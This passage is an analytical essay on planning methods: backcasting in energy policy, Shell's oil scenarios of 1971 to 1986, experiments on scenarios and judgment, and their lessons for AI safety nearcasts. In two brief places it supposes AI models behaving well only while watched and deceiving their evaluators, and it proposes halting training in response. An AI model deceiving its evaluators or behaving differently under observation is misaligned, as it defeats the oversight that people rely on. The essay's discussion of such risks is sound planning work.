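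Quist attributes the difference mainly to how the organisers ran the projects. The meat-substitute and land-use projects each had a single vision, two people who championed it, and protection from senior officials and managers. Participants contributed money and staff time, and the organisers concentrated on what would happen afterwards. The household project had no champion or high-level protection, and its organisers were more interested in academic results. Yet its participants had more influence over the content of the visions than most participants in the other two, so letting people shape a plan evidently doesn't ensure that they will carry it out.

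With only three cases, it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered. The household project had a budget of about €200,000, a tenth of what each of the others had, and Quist assessed it about six years after it ended, compared with about nine for the others. He was also close to the projects, having worked on the meat-substitute one and conducted the household one, though the household project came out worst in the assessment. His co-authors had supervised his thesis.

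### How to grade a backcast

If energy use reaches 130 quads, a forecast of 95 was wrong, but a backcast that set 95 as its goal may not have been, because perhaps nobody followed the plan. In *Integrated Backcasting*, Wilson, Tansey and Leroy describe the early soft-path studies as taking a future that experts thought desirable and analysing how feasible it was. Lovins likewise called his proportions illustrative. He wrote that the details of 2025 would remain open until after 2000, and that readers need only ask which path they preferred until then.

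The problem with this defence is that anyone whose backcast fails can blame the people who ignored it. Federal hostility may well have held back renewable energy. But a fifty-year plan will span many governments, and some are likely to oppose it. If the plan works only with continuous political support, its author should count that as a weakness from the start.

A backcast can be partly tested even if nobody adopts it, most directly by checking whether its claims about feasibility held up. Lovins claimed that the American economy could keep growing while using much less energy per dollar, and it did. He was less accurate about technologies. He put cheap solar cells among the "exotic" methods that the country could do without, and he was especially hopeful about vertical-axis wind turbines. Much of the later growth in American renewable energy came from solar cells and horizontal-axis turbines,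 often in large installations that feed the grid. This was a real error, but a forgivable one, because his plan combined a variety of small contributions and did not depend on any single device.

Readers can also check the order of a backcast's steps, especially if the author gives dates. Because Lovins expected soft technologies to overtake nuclear power from the 1990s, readers could see by 1999, 26 years before the end date, that the supply side of his plan was far behind. They could not have seen this so early if he had given only a final target. His claim that the hard and soft paths excluded each other now looks too strong. The United States built about a hundred reactors and many coal plants, and still added a lot of wind and solar power after 2000. But it stopped well short of the full hard path, so Lovins may have been right that completing it would have ruled out the soft one.

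Finally, one can ask, as Quist did, whether anyone used the plan. But it is hard to know what those people would have done without it. Campina might have developed a meat substitute anyway, since vegetarian food was already gaining market share. Take-up is therefore perhaps the hardest result to interpret, although it is the easiest to observe. It also doesn't show that the plan was sound, because people can carry out the first steps of a plan whose later steps are impossible.

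### What an AI safety backcast would need

Energy planners who disagree about much else can still agree on how to measure energy. Lovins and his opponents could use the same official statistics, and the goal that Damsø and colleagues set for Zealand, "all energy from renewable sources by 2050", is clear enough that everyone will know whether the region has met it. An AI safety backcast would need an end state that people with different views about AI accept and can measure. The end state in Karnofsky's nearcast, in which misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat, has no unit of measurement. Observers also could not easily confirm that the world had reached it if AI systems behave well only while people are watching, whereas a coal plant burns the same amount of coal whether or not anyone is measuring.

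Planners could replace "safe" with measurable conditions and put dates on them. They might require, for example, that every leading developer can withstand a foreign state's attempt to steal its models, or that an outside inspector can halt any large training run within a day. But a world that met both conditions might still be in serious danger, so the planners would also have to argue that their milestones together lead to the outcome they want. Energy planners don't have to make that argument, because the total is by definition the sum of all the fuels.

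Time is the other difficulty. Lovins allowed 49 years, and when his plan fell behind in the 1990s, a quarter of a century remained to change it. Damsø and colleagues planned for Zealand to produce a surplus of 41.6 petajoules of electricity, which leaves room for less efficient plants if something unforeseen happens. They also noted that the region had little formal authority over energy, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to enact the plan, and persuading them would take time too.

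A developer that expects transformative AI within a year cannot learn from a missed milestone in this way. It would have to build the slack into its plan from the start, for example by reserving staff and computing power or by securing agreement that it may stop. It would also need milestones a few weeks apart and someone responsible for changing the plan when it misses one.

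## Shell's scenarios of 1971 to 1973 and the future its managers took for granted

Oil companies planned much like the energy forecasters whom Robinson criticised, by assuming that past growth would continue. In 1965 the Anglo-Dutch group Royal Dutch Shell introduced a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered the whole business from the oil well to the petrol station. It planned the first year in detail and the next five in outline. Pierre Wack, a French economist, joined Shell's central planning group in London in 1971 and became the company's best-known scenario planner. In his *Harvard Business Review* article *Scenarios* (1985), he recalls that managers had unconsciously designed the system for a familiar world of "more of the same".

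Looking six years ahead was not enough for a company whose projects took about five years to build and ten more to pay for themselves. Shell therefore also commissioned studies of the year 2000 and asked a dozen of its largest businesses to look 15 years ahead. The studies concluded that, although buyers had long had plenty of oil to choose from, spare capacity would soon run out and the producers around the Persian Gulf would gain control of the market. Shell had this warning before it adopted scenario planning, and Wack spent the next few years trying to get managers to act on it.

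### The official future

An organisation's official future is the picture of the future that its members share and plan by, often without stating it. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, popularised the term in his book *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Shell's official future around 1970 amounted to a working rule, which Wack sums up as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets."

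The rule had worked for decades because oil demand had always grown faster than the economy, so a company that built too much soon needed the extra capacity. A 10% surplus of refineries disappears in about 17 months if demand grows by 7% a year, but takes nearly five years to disappear at 2%. The rule was sound as long as demand grew quickly, and managers had no reason to mention this condition because they had never seen demand grow slowly.

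Shell's structure also kept the assumption hidden. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, describe a group with two parent companies, two headquarters and a committee of managing directors in place of a chief executive. Consensus was crucial, and the corporate view of the future was largely "implicit and unarticulated", which made it particularly hard to change. Anyone could dispute a figure in Shell's written forecasts more easily than the unstated belief that next year's figure would always be higher.

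### Four scenarios that led to no decision

Early in 1971 even Shell's planners had a narrow view of what might happen. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) describes a planning paper from that January whose writers apparently could not imagine oil costing more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in 1974.

Later that year Wack and his colleague Ted Newland, who had written Shell's study of the year 2000, helped to prepare a first set of scenarios for top management. By Wack's account there were four:

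- Scenario I was "surprise-free", meaning that present trends continued without a break. The planners took it almost whole from the 1965 system.
- In Scenario II the producer governments tripled their tax on oil in 1975, when their agreement with the oil companies, signed in Tehran in 1971, came up for renegotiation. Economic growth and oil demand then slowed.
- In Scenario III the economy grew half as fast as in the first, with more protectionism.
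- In Scenario IV coal and nuclear power took some of oil's market.

Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, a history based partly on Wack's papers, counts three scenarios but agrees that the managers listened and did nothing.

Wack didn't attribute this to timidity, since the same people regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling a well that might be dry. For drilling, they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations, and familiar ways to spread the risk. The scenarios gave them several possible levels of tax and demand but no basis for judging between them. Wack had met the problem before at Shell's French company, where he combined two uncertainties (a lot of natural gas or a little, an open French oil market or a protected one) to get four futures. Each suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted.

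Convergence Analysis's table of AI timelines and safety difficulty could fail in the same way. Its cells are useful only if somebody also works out what makes a short timeline or a hard safety problem more likely, and what a developer could observe to determine which cell describes its situation.

### Separating what is settled from what is uncertain

Wack's remedy was to look for predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example is a heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. The flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. A planner who treats the flood as one of several possibilities wastes attention that managers should give to what is still uncertain.

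To find such elements in the oil market, the planners studied each producer country and asked how much oil it had and how much money it could usefully spend, which they called its absorptive capacity. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had ample reserves but could not spend the income from pumping them quickly. Indonesia, Algeria and Venezuela could spend almost anything they earned but had limited reserves. Libya and Qatar were limited in both respects. No country had both ample reserves and ample absorptive capacity, so none had a good reason to produce as much as the oil companies were counting on. Wack observes that the growth in the surprise-free scenario might have been possible if Indonesia had owned Saudi Arabia's oil.

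The planners then considered how each government's interests would change over time. Iran would find more oil than it produced for about five years, after which its reserves would shrink, and it would probably stop expanding output and push for higher prices. The oil companies' plans required the Saudis to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but much of the revenue would have sat in banks losing value to inflation, so leaving the oil in the ground was a better investment. Meanwhile, American gas production had stopped growing, nuclear plants were behind schedule, and Japan's oil demand was rising by about 20% a year.

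Calling the result "predetermined" was a stretch, because a government, unlike a flood, can act against its interest or see its interest differently. The historian Nuno Luis Madureira gives evidence on both sides in an article for *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, edited by Bösch and Graf (2014). Libya ordered cuts that reduced its output from 3.7 million to 2.9 million barrels a day within five months of 1970, and Kuwait froze production after members of its parliament questioned the size of its reserves. These governments were already behaving as Wack's analysis implied. But Saudi Arabia, the most important case, raised production from 3.2 million to 8.3 million barrels a day between January 1970 and September 1973, which was consistent with the official future.

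### The 1972 scenarios and the three miracles

In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted around the Tehran renegotiation of 1975. In its three versions, private companies dealt with the shortage, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed. In the B family, enough energy was somehow available.

The planners thought the A family much more likely. They wrote the B family mainly for the managers who disagreed, and used each version to work out what would have to happen for the managers' expectations to come true. B1 reconciled supply and demand through ten years of low economic growth, which was hard to believe when a boom was starting and which voters would not have tolerated. In B2 the world muddled through because producers and consumers both showed great restraint. In B3, the "three-miracles"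 scenario, demand grew as everyone expected and producers met it.

The first miracle was geological. To meet the forecast demand for 1985, Saudi Arabia would have to produce 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in each oil province. The trouble was that B3 needed success in all of them. With four provinces and independent results, the chance would be

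0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1%. (Wack gives no combined figure. Results in different provinces are not fully independent, since better exploration methods would help everywhere, so the real chance was probably somewhat higher.)

The second miracle, a political one, was that producer governments, including those with no use for the money, would run down their only valuable resource to suit their customers. The third was that there would be no war in the Middle East, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand for more than a decade. In earlier crises some country could always pump more, but under B3 every well would already be running at full capacity.

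Before B3, managers could dismiss a crisis as far-fetched and treat continued growth as the cautious assumption. In B3, the planners accepted the managers' forecast and listed the conditions it required, with odds from the company's own geologists. Anyone who still believed the forecast had to say which condition was plausible. By Wack's account, it was the B family that caught top management's attention, because it "destroyed the ground many of them had chosen to stand on."

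The technique can be abused, because almost any future looks miraculous if a planner breaks it into enough conditions and multiplies their probabilities. The A scenarios also depended on several things happening together. The argument therefore holds only if each condition is really necessary. Shell's planners checked this fairly well, because B1 and B2 covered the two main ways to do without the miracles, which were slower growth in demand and early cutbacks by consumers.

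### Why the familiar future stayed in the set

Wack thought a surprise-free scenario rarely comes to pass, but he considered it essential because managers who recognise their own outlook in one of the scenarios will take part in the discussion. If every scenario looks alien to them, they are likely to feel threatened and reject the whole set. Wilkinson and Kupers quote his comparison with feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to be in front of the fish but close enough for it to reach.

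In the 1973 scenarios the planners made the disruption their surprise-free scenario. They dropped the B family, but the economy was booming and many executives were reluctant to stop building refineries and ordering tankers. To represent this optimism, the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, which they regarded as illusions. In Phantom I the disruption came five years late, and in Phantom II 15 years late. Wack could imagine such a delay only if someone found another Middle East's worth of oil in a country able to spend the revenue, or if the consuming countries seized control of the producers.

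The planners used the phantoms to measure regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. A manager who cancels a refinery because they expect a crisis will regret it if the crisis doesn't come. The planners chose 5 and 15 years because a new facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay off.

Suppose a refinery costs $100 million, takes five years to build, and then earns $15 million a year until the disruption. In Phantom I it opens just as the disruption arrives, so the company loses its $100 million and should have cancelled. In Phantom II the refinery earns $150 million over ten years, so cancelling it would have meant missing a $50 million profit. If *q* is the probability of the 15-year delay, and in every other case the disruption comes within five years, the expected regret in millions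 of dollars is 50*q* for cancelling and 100(1 − *q*) for building. Cancelling is better unless *q* is more than two-thirds. These figures are invented and leave out interest, but they show that the exercise was useful because an executive could think the planners were probably wrong about the timing and still conclude that the refinery should be cancelled.

### Thirteen months of warning

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Within two weeks Arab oil ministers had raised prices, cut production and announced an embargo against Israel's supporters. The September 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975, so the managers who heard them had 13 months to prepare instead of the expected three years or so.

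After the 1972 presentation, top management adopted scenario planning in the central offices and larger operating companies and decided to warn governments informally. The planners then held long meetings with the next level of managers, who seemed appreciative. Yet Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard. He doesn't explain how he counted them, but the estimate is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on his own method.

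Wack concluded that planners had to change how managers pictured the world, and that a good document was not enough to do this. Turnbull reports that during a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, Wack and Newland decided to frustrate Shell's senior executives for four or five days until they gave in to the scenarios' logic. He compares this strategy to that of a cult. Another approach was to involve executives earlier. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that senior leaders had more ownership of Shell's later scenarios, which had a far deeper impact even if they were perhaps less farsighted.

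Wack says that the 1973 scenarios succeeded where those of 1972 had failed. Their central image was a canoeist who hears white water around the bend and must prepare for "the rapids". But he adds that the events of October soon convinced anyone who still doubted, so it is hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the crisis. It is also uncertain when the planners began to use the image. According to Jefferson, a colleague named Gareth Price coined the term "rapids", and it first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Andersson (2021) writes in *Ghost in a Shell* that the planners began work on the Rapids scenarios in 1971. Shell did issue a paper in May 1973 with a single scenario of serious trouble in the oil market, so it had warned of trouble before the embargo, but the image of the rapids may have come later.

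### What others expected

According to Madureira, most official and business forecasters in Europe and the United States did not come close to anticipating the crisis. They expected that oil prices would follow inflation or rise slightly faster, that the 1971 agreements would hold for five years, and that competition among producers would then bring prices down. They worried about an embargo, and several governments planned to increase their emergency stocks. Few forecasters considered that producers might cut output to earn more.

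| Who | When | Price per barrel expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shell planning paper (Jefferson) | January 1971 | No more than $2.75 by 1975 |
| European official and utility estimates (Madureira) | 1971 to 1972 | $3 to $4.50 in 1985, in 1971 prices |
| Shell's highest scenario (Jefferson) | January 1973 | $6.15 |
| Shell's planners and James Akins (Madureira) | Before the crisis | $5 by 1975, $7 or $8 by 1985 |

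Akins, who directed the US State Department's office of fuels and energy, reached much the same view as Shell's planners without writing any scenarios. He drew on his knowledge of Arab governments and recent history. He and Shell's planners, whom everyone else considered alarmists, expected the oil price to double by 1975. Instead it rose fourfold, almost at once, and after the second oil shock at the end of the decade it averaged about $10 in 1971 prices. Madureira judges that Akins, Wack and Newland "almost succeeded". They were right about the direction of the price and much of the reasoning, but missed the date and size of the rise and the recession and inflation that followed.

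One of the closest guesses came from the British cabinet's think-tank, run by Shell's former research director Victor Rothschild. Turnbull describes its report of May 1973, which drew on Shell's scenarios but gave a worst-case price of $9, above the prices in Shell's January book.

Historians and economists disagree about what caused the price rise, and the answer determines whether Shell's planners were right for the right reasons. Some stress the war and the political aims of Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Others argue that a jump was coming anyway, because demand had outrun supply while long-term agreements held the price down. The prices of other industrial commodities rose about as much in the same period, which supports this view. A third group stresses that governments were taking ownership of their oil and wanted it to last. Shell's planners relied on the second and third explanations and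 gave political events a small role. If the war was decisive, the planners were partly lucky, because Egypt was preparing its attack in secret in 1972 while they were finishing the A and B scenarios.

### How much Shell gained

Shell (2013) claims that the 1973 scenarios brought it gains "running into the billions of dollars", because it sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. The figure is the company's own, from a booklet celebrating its scenario work. A fair test would compare Shell's refinery investments after 1973 with those of Exxon, BP and other rivals, and estimate how much of any difference was due to the scenarios.

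Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario work. They report "no solid examples" of Shell having anticipated developments better than other companies, including the oil crises of the 1970s. Their account is the most damaging to the success story because they might have been expected to defend it. They do believe that scenarios helped managers talk about unwelcome possibilities and adapt quickly, but these benefits are much harder to measure.

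According to Andersson, BP had also foreseen, in 1967, that producers might restrict supply, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies warned governments too. Andersson argues that Wack and Schwartz turned the scenarios into a myth, and that Shell used them to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies still had a lasting role. If so, the planners had a motive to present the crisis as inevitable, apart from any evidence that it was.

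The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. That seems too strong. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show an influence on the company, and Jefferson gives examples, some of which turned out badly. Planners expected higher oil prices to benefit coal and nuclear power, which led Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business from Gulf Oil in 1973. Shell sold its share back in 1981 after deciding that the reactor could not be built profitably. A strategy+business article on Wack's legacy mentions other very costly investments of the 1970s and 1980s that the scenarios might have prevented but didn't. Turnbull, however, credits Shell's diversification after 1967 with helping it find the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971, before the best-known scenarios existed.

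The record supports the claim that Shell's planners understood the producers' interests better than most official forecasters did, and that some of the company's decisions changed as a result. It doesn't establish that Shell came out of 1973 richer than it would have been with ordinary forecasts and alert managers. Shell's correct view of the oil market also led it to make a bad purchase, the reactor business.

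### The same questions for a nearcast

Karnofsky's nearcast has the advantage that Wack saw in a surprise-free scenario. Readers recognise Magma's world and can start discussing decisions at once. Wack's next step would be to ask what that world requires to stay as it is. Magma's lead would have to last, although employees change jobs and thieves may copy models. Officials would have to leave the main decisions to the company, and research would have to continue at roughly the same pace even though AI could almost automate it. Any of these might hold. A planner who wants to rely on all three should ask specialists for the odds of each and then consider the odds of all three together, as Shell's planners did with the oil provinces.

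Some features of a present-like world pass this test easily. A large data centre that nobody has started to build will not be running in twelve months, and a company can't train many experienced safety researchers in that time. These are close to being predetermined elements, so a nearcast can safely rest on them, but the company's lead over its rivals is not predetermined.

Magma could also use phantom scenarios to ask how much it would regret having stopped its other projects if transformative AI came several years later than its leaders expect. Shell's planners based the length of their delays on the life of a refinery, and Magma could base its own on facts about its business, such as how long it could survive without new revenue.

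The exercise would be less convincing for AI than it was for oil. Wack could start from figures for reserves, populations and imports that his readers broadly accepted. Nobody can say with similar confidence how much AI will speed up AI research, or what a government will do when it believes a company is close to transformative AI. Managers in the two industries are probably about equally prone to dismissing bad news.

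## Shell's 1980s price exercise and the evidence that scenario work changes judgment

Wack had tried to persuade Shell's managers that an oil crisis was coming. In 1985 the company's planners tried an exercise that needed less persuasion, asking managers to suppose that the price of oil had collapsed and decide what they would do, regardless of how likely they thought a collapse was. Arie de Geus, who coordinated group planning at Shell, made the general case for working this way in his 1988 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Planning as Learning". According to *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes*, a page on his website, the article was partly an argument with colleagues, many of whom doubted that top managers in a company like Shell could be said to "learn" when they made decisions.

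### A price collapse on paper

Shell had a lot to lose if oil became cheap. De Geus (1990) recalled in *Stockton Lecture* that between the early 1970s and 1986 the company put up to 70% of its available capital into finding and producing oil, and that this side of the business grew from about 30% of the group's portfolio to about 50%.

The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*, which relies on de Geus's recollections, describes how the planners brought the top managers together when oil cost $28 a barrel and was rising. The planners told them that it was April 1986 and that the price had fallen from $30 at the end of 1985 to $16. De Geus remembered that $16 "was the end of the world to oil people". The managers were not to argue about whether the price would fall. The planners asked them what their governments and competitors would do, and what, if anything, they would do themselves.

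The actual oil price began to fall in December 1985 and reached $10 in April 1986. By then, as a result of the discussions, Shell had assigned 150 engineers to design a cheaper oil platform. While other companies announced mass layoffs and tightened central control, Shell announced two new North Sea fields and gave its operating companies more freedom to adapt.

Shell's decision to commit the engineers is the best evidence that the exercise changed judgment, because Shell made it before the price fell and would have had to pay them even if oil had stayed at $28. But a cheaper platform is worth having at any oil price, so managers could approve the work without taking the scenario very seriously. The new fields are weaker evidence. Companies take years to explore and appraise an offshore field, so the exercise can at most have stopped Shell from cancelling projects already under way. Wilkinson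 and Kupers report that Shell's top management largely ignored its 1980s scenarios about global growth and shifts of power, so the price exercise may have been an exception in a bad decade for scenario planning at Shell.

### Two views of what a plan is for

Judged as a prediction, Shell's exercise did fairly well. It got the direction and month of the price fall right, though it imagined a fall of just under half and the real one was two-thirds. De Geus thought accuracy was the wrong standard. He saw planning as an exercise that changed how managers perceived events and responded to them, which it could do even if the imagined price was badly wrong. A member of Shell's scenario team made the same point when managers praised the team for predicting the 1973 crisis. He told them the planners were "personal trainers", not forecasters.

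De Geus thought the training works by giving a board a plan it can remember later. The energy consultant Daniel Yergin told him that oil company boards often discussed in 1985 whether the price would fall, but that he knew of none that had asked what it would do if the price fell. (Yergin either meant companies other than Shell or hadn't heard about its exercise.) De Geus thought a board could spend many hours on the first question without reaching a conclusion, while the second would lead to a plan.

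De Geus took this idea from the Swedish neurobiologist David Ingvar, who suggested that the brain stores plans as a "memory of the future" and uses them to filter incoming information. De Geus's example is a Frenchman driving through London in the rush hour with the radio on. Most drivers would not notice a brief report of a walk-out at Dover, but he does because he plans to catch a ferry there that evening. By analogy, a company with only one plan will miss news that matters only in other futures. This is plausible, but a board may not filter information as a brain does, so the analogy needs evidence from companies.

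De Geus offers some evidence from decisions to change a company's structure or products. His group measured delays of 18 months, and sometimes five years or more, between the first signal and the action. He claims that letting managers explore options before they had to decide, for instance with a computer model of the business, made this process three times as fast. That would reduce 18 months to six. The 1986 oil price collapse took about four months, so even the faster company would have reacted too late unless it had started early. De Geus doesn't say which decisions he compared, or whether the faster ones were also easier.

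People often sum up the learning view with President Eisenhower's remark that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Eisenhower Library dates it to a speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957. Eisenhower had heard the saying in the Army, and the blog post *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (2019) retells the story he used to illustrate it. Before the First World War, American instructors used maps of Alsace-Lorraine in training. Reformers decided that the region was irrelevant to American forces and switched to maps of an area at home. About two years later, American soldiers were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine. In the passage that *The Next Hurricane Harvey* (2018) reprints, Eisenhower then reasons that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone has planned.

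The story only partly supports the saying. Officers who trained on maps of America learned to move and supply an army, and that skill carried over to France. But knowing the terrain would also have helped, and they didn't because the reformers had wrongly predicted where the Army would fight. Choosing what to rehearse involves a forecast, even if nobody scores it.

### Experiments on scenarios and judgment

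Companies had used scenario planning since the 1960s, but researchers had rarely tested it. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a literature search that found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affected managers' judgment, all of which used students.

*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments on confidence and two on whether people's beliefs were consistent with one another. In the confidence experiments, MBA students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they had used scenarios, which means they had become less confident. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios offset people's usual overconfidence with another bias, the conjunction fallacy. People tend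 to find a detailed story more likely than a single event within it, although the probability of A and B together can never exceed the probability of A alone. A vivid story can therefore make an unusual outcome seem more likely.

The two errors may differ in size. When people say they are 90% sure that a value lies in a range, the range should contain it nine times out of ten. Wider ranges are therefore an improvement for someone whose ranges contain the true value only five times out of ten, but not for someone whose ranges already contain it nine times out of ten.

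Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast such things as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades. In contrast to Schoemaker's results, students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, so Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment was better designed, and its result should concern people who hope scenarios will make managers humbler. Phadnis and colleagues think that either the missing control group or the greater familiarity of Schoemaker's subjects with their task might explain the conflict.

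In the third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that using scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in another way, for instance as losses instead of gains. The students also rated their decisions as better, but that is weak evidence because people may well think more highly of a decision they have put effort into.

Phadnis and colleagues tested experts who were advising on real investments. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted to know what roads, railways and ports their regions would need over the next 30 years. The agencies picked the participants, including transport executives, owners of haulage firms and government planners. A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The organisers then randomly assigned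 each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of occupations in each. In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario and judged the investments in it. In the afternoon, everyone met to compare the results across all the scenarios. The experts answered the original questions again after each session.

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investments judged | 16 | 15 |
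| Pairs of answers, before the workshop and at its end | 343 | 285 |
| Pairs in which the advice or the confidence changed | 189 (55.1%) | 198 (69.5%) |
| Overall confidence | No significant change | 0.811 before, 0.814 after |

The experts therefore changed their minds often without becoming more or less confident on average. At the state department they also became somewhat more sceptical, favouring an investment in 274 of 343 answers before the workshop (80%) and in 249 afterwards (73%).

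The agencies needed every expert's advice, so there was no control group. Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, and the port's seven-point confidence scale left more room for small changes than a four-point scale. The percentages in the table therefore overstate the scenarios' effect by an unknown amount. The samples are also smaller than they look, because each investment received only about 20 usable pairs of answers.

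A more convincing result is that, after the morning session, experts tended to favour an investment more if it had done well in their own scenario, and less if it had done badly. How far they moved depended on how confident they had been beforehand. The organisers had assigned the scenarios at random, so differences in the groups' prior beliefs can't easily explain the shift. Phadnis and colleagues also found that after seeing several scenarios, experts preferred more flexible ways of making an investment. For example, a port might buy land now and decide later whether to build on it.

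Both results support de Geus's claim that scenario work changes judgment, but the first should worry nearcasters. The experts' advice for the next 30 years shifted towards whatever suited the scenario they had drawn by lot, even though the draw was no evidence of which future was more likely. The experts saw the other scenarios that afternoon, whereas people who read only a nearcast don't see any alternatives.

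Evidence on whole companies is harder to interpret. Phadnis and colleagues cite a study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) that found faster growth and higher profits among companies that used scenario planning, but they point out that successful companies may be more likely to take it up. Wilkinson and Kupers are more impressed by a later survey of 77 large companies, in which Rohrbeck and Schwarz found that formal foresight work helped companies perceive change and respond to it. However, such a survey also can't rule out the possibility that successful companies are more likely to do this work.

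### Tetlock's inflated probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from political experts and checked them against events. He also asked experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that they came to see more of the possible futures as likely, so the probabilities they gave to a complete set of alternatives added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but their open-mindedness counted against them in this exercise.

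In a made-up version of Shell's exercise, managers start with these probabilities for next year's oil price, then work through a detailed story for each price range.

| Price per barrel | Before | After | After, rescaled to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above $25 | 70% | 65% | 52% |
| $15 to $25 | 20% | 35% | 28% |
| Below $15 | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 125% | 100% |

The managers have doubled their estimate of the chance of a collapse without learning anything new about oil. If preparing for one costs $60 million and would save $400 million, the expected saving rises from $40 million to $80 million, so preparing now seems worth the cost when it didn't before. The managers may have underestimated the risk before, but they can't learn from the exercise whether they did.

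A nearcast carries the same danger. Someone who spends a week picturing Magma's final year may well raise their estimate of the chance that transformative AI will come soon, and then use that estimate to set a budget.

### When learning excuses everything

If the oil price had risen to $40 in 1986, Shell's planners could still have said that the exercise had made managers more flexible. Someone who judges plans only by what people learned from them can excuse any wrong plan and take credit for any that come true. De Geus's own measure, a faster and better response, is fair, but people tend to remember their response to a crisis as better prepared than it was.

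*Strategy Reviews as Learning*, an essay on de Geus's website, shows how a later check can change how successful an intervention appears. Over four years, an internal consultancy at Shell helped some 40 operating companies and business units work through difficult decisions. The consultants interviewed managers, fed the results back to them, and helped them build a shared picture of the problem. The units paid for this themselves and were so keen on it that top management worried they were handing over their responsibilities. Many difficult decisions followed, but checks two or three years later found "not a trace" of the more systematic methods the consultants had introduced.

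The decisions may still have been good. But anyone who had judged the work by its popularity, or by the decisions that came straight after it, would have concluded that Shell's managers had learned a better way to make decisions. The essay deserves credit for reporting the failure.

The remedy is to have participants write down what they believe and what they would do, both before and after the exercise. In 1985, Shell could have asked each manager how likely oil was to fall below $20 a barrel within a year, which projects they would cut first, and how long they would need to decide. In 1986, it could have compared their answers with what they did. Because its operating companies were largely independent, Shell could also have run the exercise in a randomly chosen half of them and used the rest as a control group.

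### A yearly record for nearcasts

Karnofsky's hope that repeated nearcasts would provide feedback is partly testable even if transformative AI never arrives, because a developer can check each year whether the rest of the world stayed as its nearcast assumed. Its staff could keep a record like this one (the entries are invented):

| What to write down | Example | What to check a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
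| The company's present position | Two rivals within four months; 60 safety researchers | Whether this was accurate at the time |
| What will persist, with probabilities | 80% that neither rival will overtake us | How often the 80% statements came true |
| The chance of transformative AI within a year, before and after the exercise | 8% before, 14% after | What new fact, if any, justified the rise |
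| Each recommendation and the fact it depends on | Use our lead for testing if it exceeds three months | Whether the advice changed when the fact did |
| Responses to smaller events | Halt training within a day if a model deceives its evaluators | What the company did if it happened |

The smaller events in the last row matter most for the learning view because they test behaviour as well as belief. A company may never face Magma's final decision, but in most years something smaller will go wrong. If its staff wrote that they would stop training within a day and then took three weeks, they have learned something they could not have learned by comparing two documents.

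The recommendations may change from year to year only because different people wrote them, as may have happened between Karnofsky's scenario and Redwood's. To check for this, the company could also give last year's description of the world to a new team that hasn't seen last year's advice. If the new team recommends something different, the change comes from the people rather than from events.

The company should also put the same questions to some employees who don't take part, since people may get better at forecasting simply through practice. It would need several years of results. Suppose a participant gives 80% to each of 20 statements about the coming year. About 16 should come true if that confidence is justified, and about 14 if the right figure is 70%. Chance typically moves the total by about two, so one year of results isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. After five years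 and 100 statements, the expected gap is ten and chance typically moves the total by four or five, which is just about enough to tell them apart. In practice it would take longer, because a single breakthrough by a rival could make several statements false at once.

Five years is a long time for a company that expects transformative AI within a year. It could hold the exercise every quarter, but fewer statements would prove true or false within three months, and it would still get only three or four rounds if its leaders are right about the timing. Repeated nearcasts therefore give the most feedback if transformative AI arrives late, whereas Karnofsky thought nearcasts would be most valuable if it arrived early.

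## War Plan Orange and the rehearsal of war with a named adversary

The United States Navy spent decades repeating the kind of exercise Karnofsky hoped for, in its case for a war against Japan. Its officers began to study such a war around 1906, and they played it as a war game well over a hundred times between 1919 and 1941 at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Officers who had played these games commanded much of the fleet when war came.

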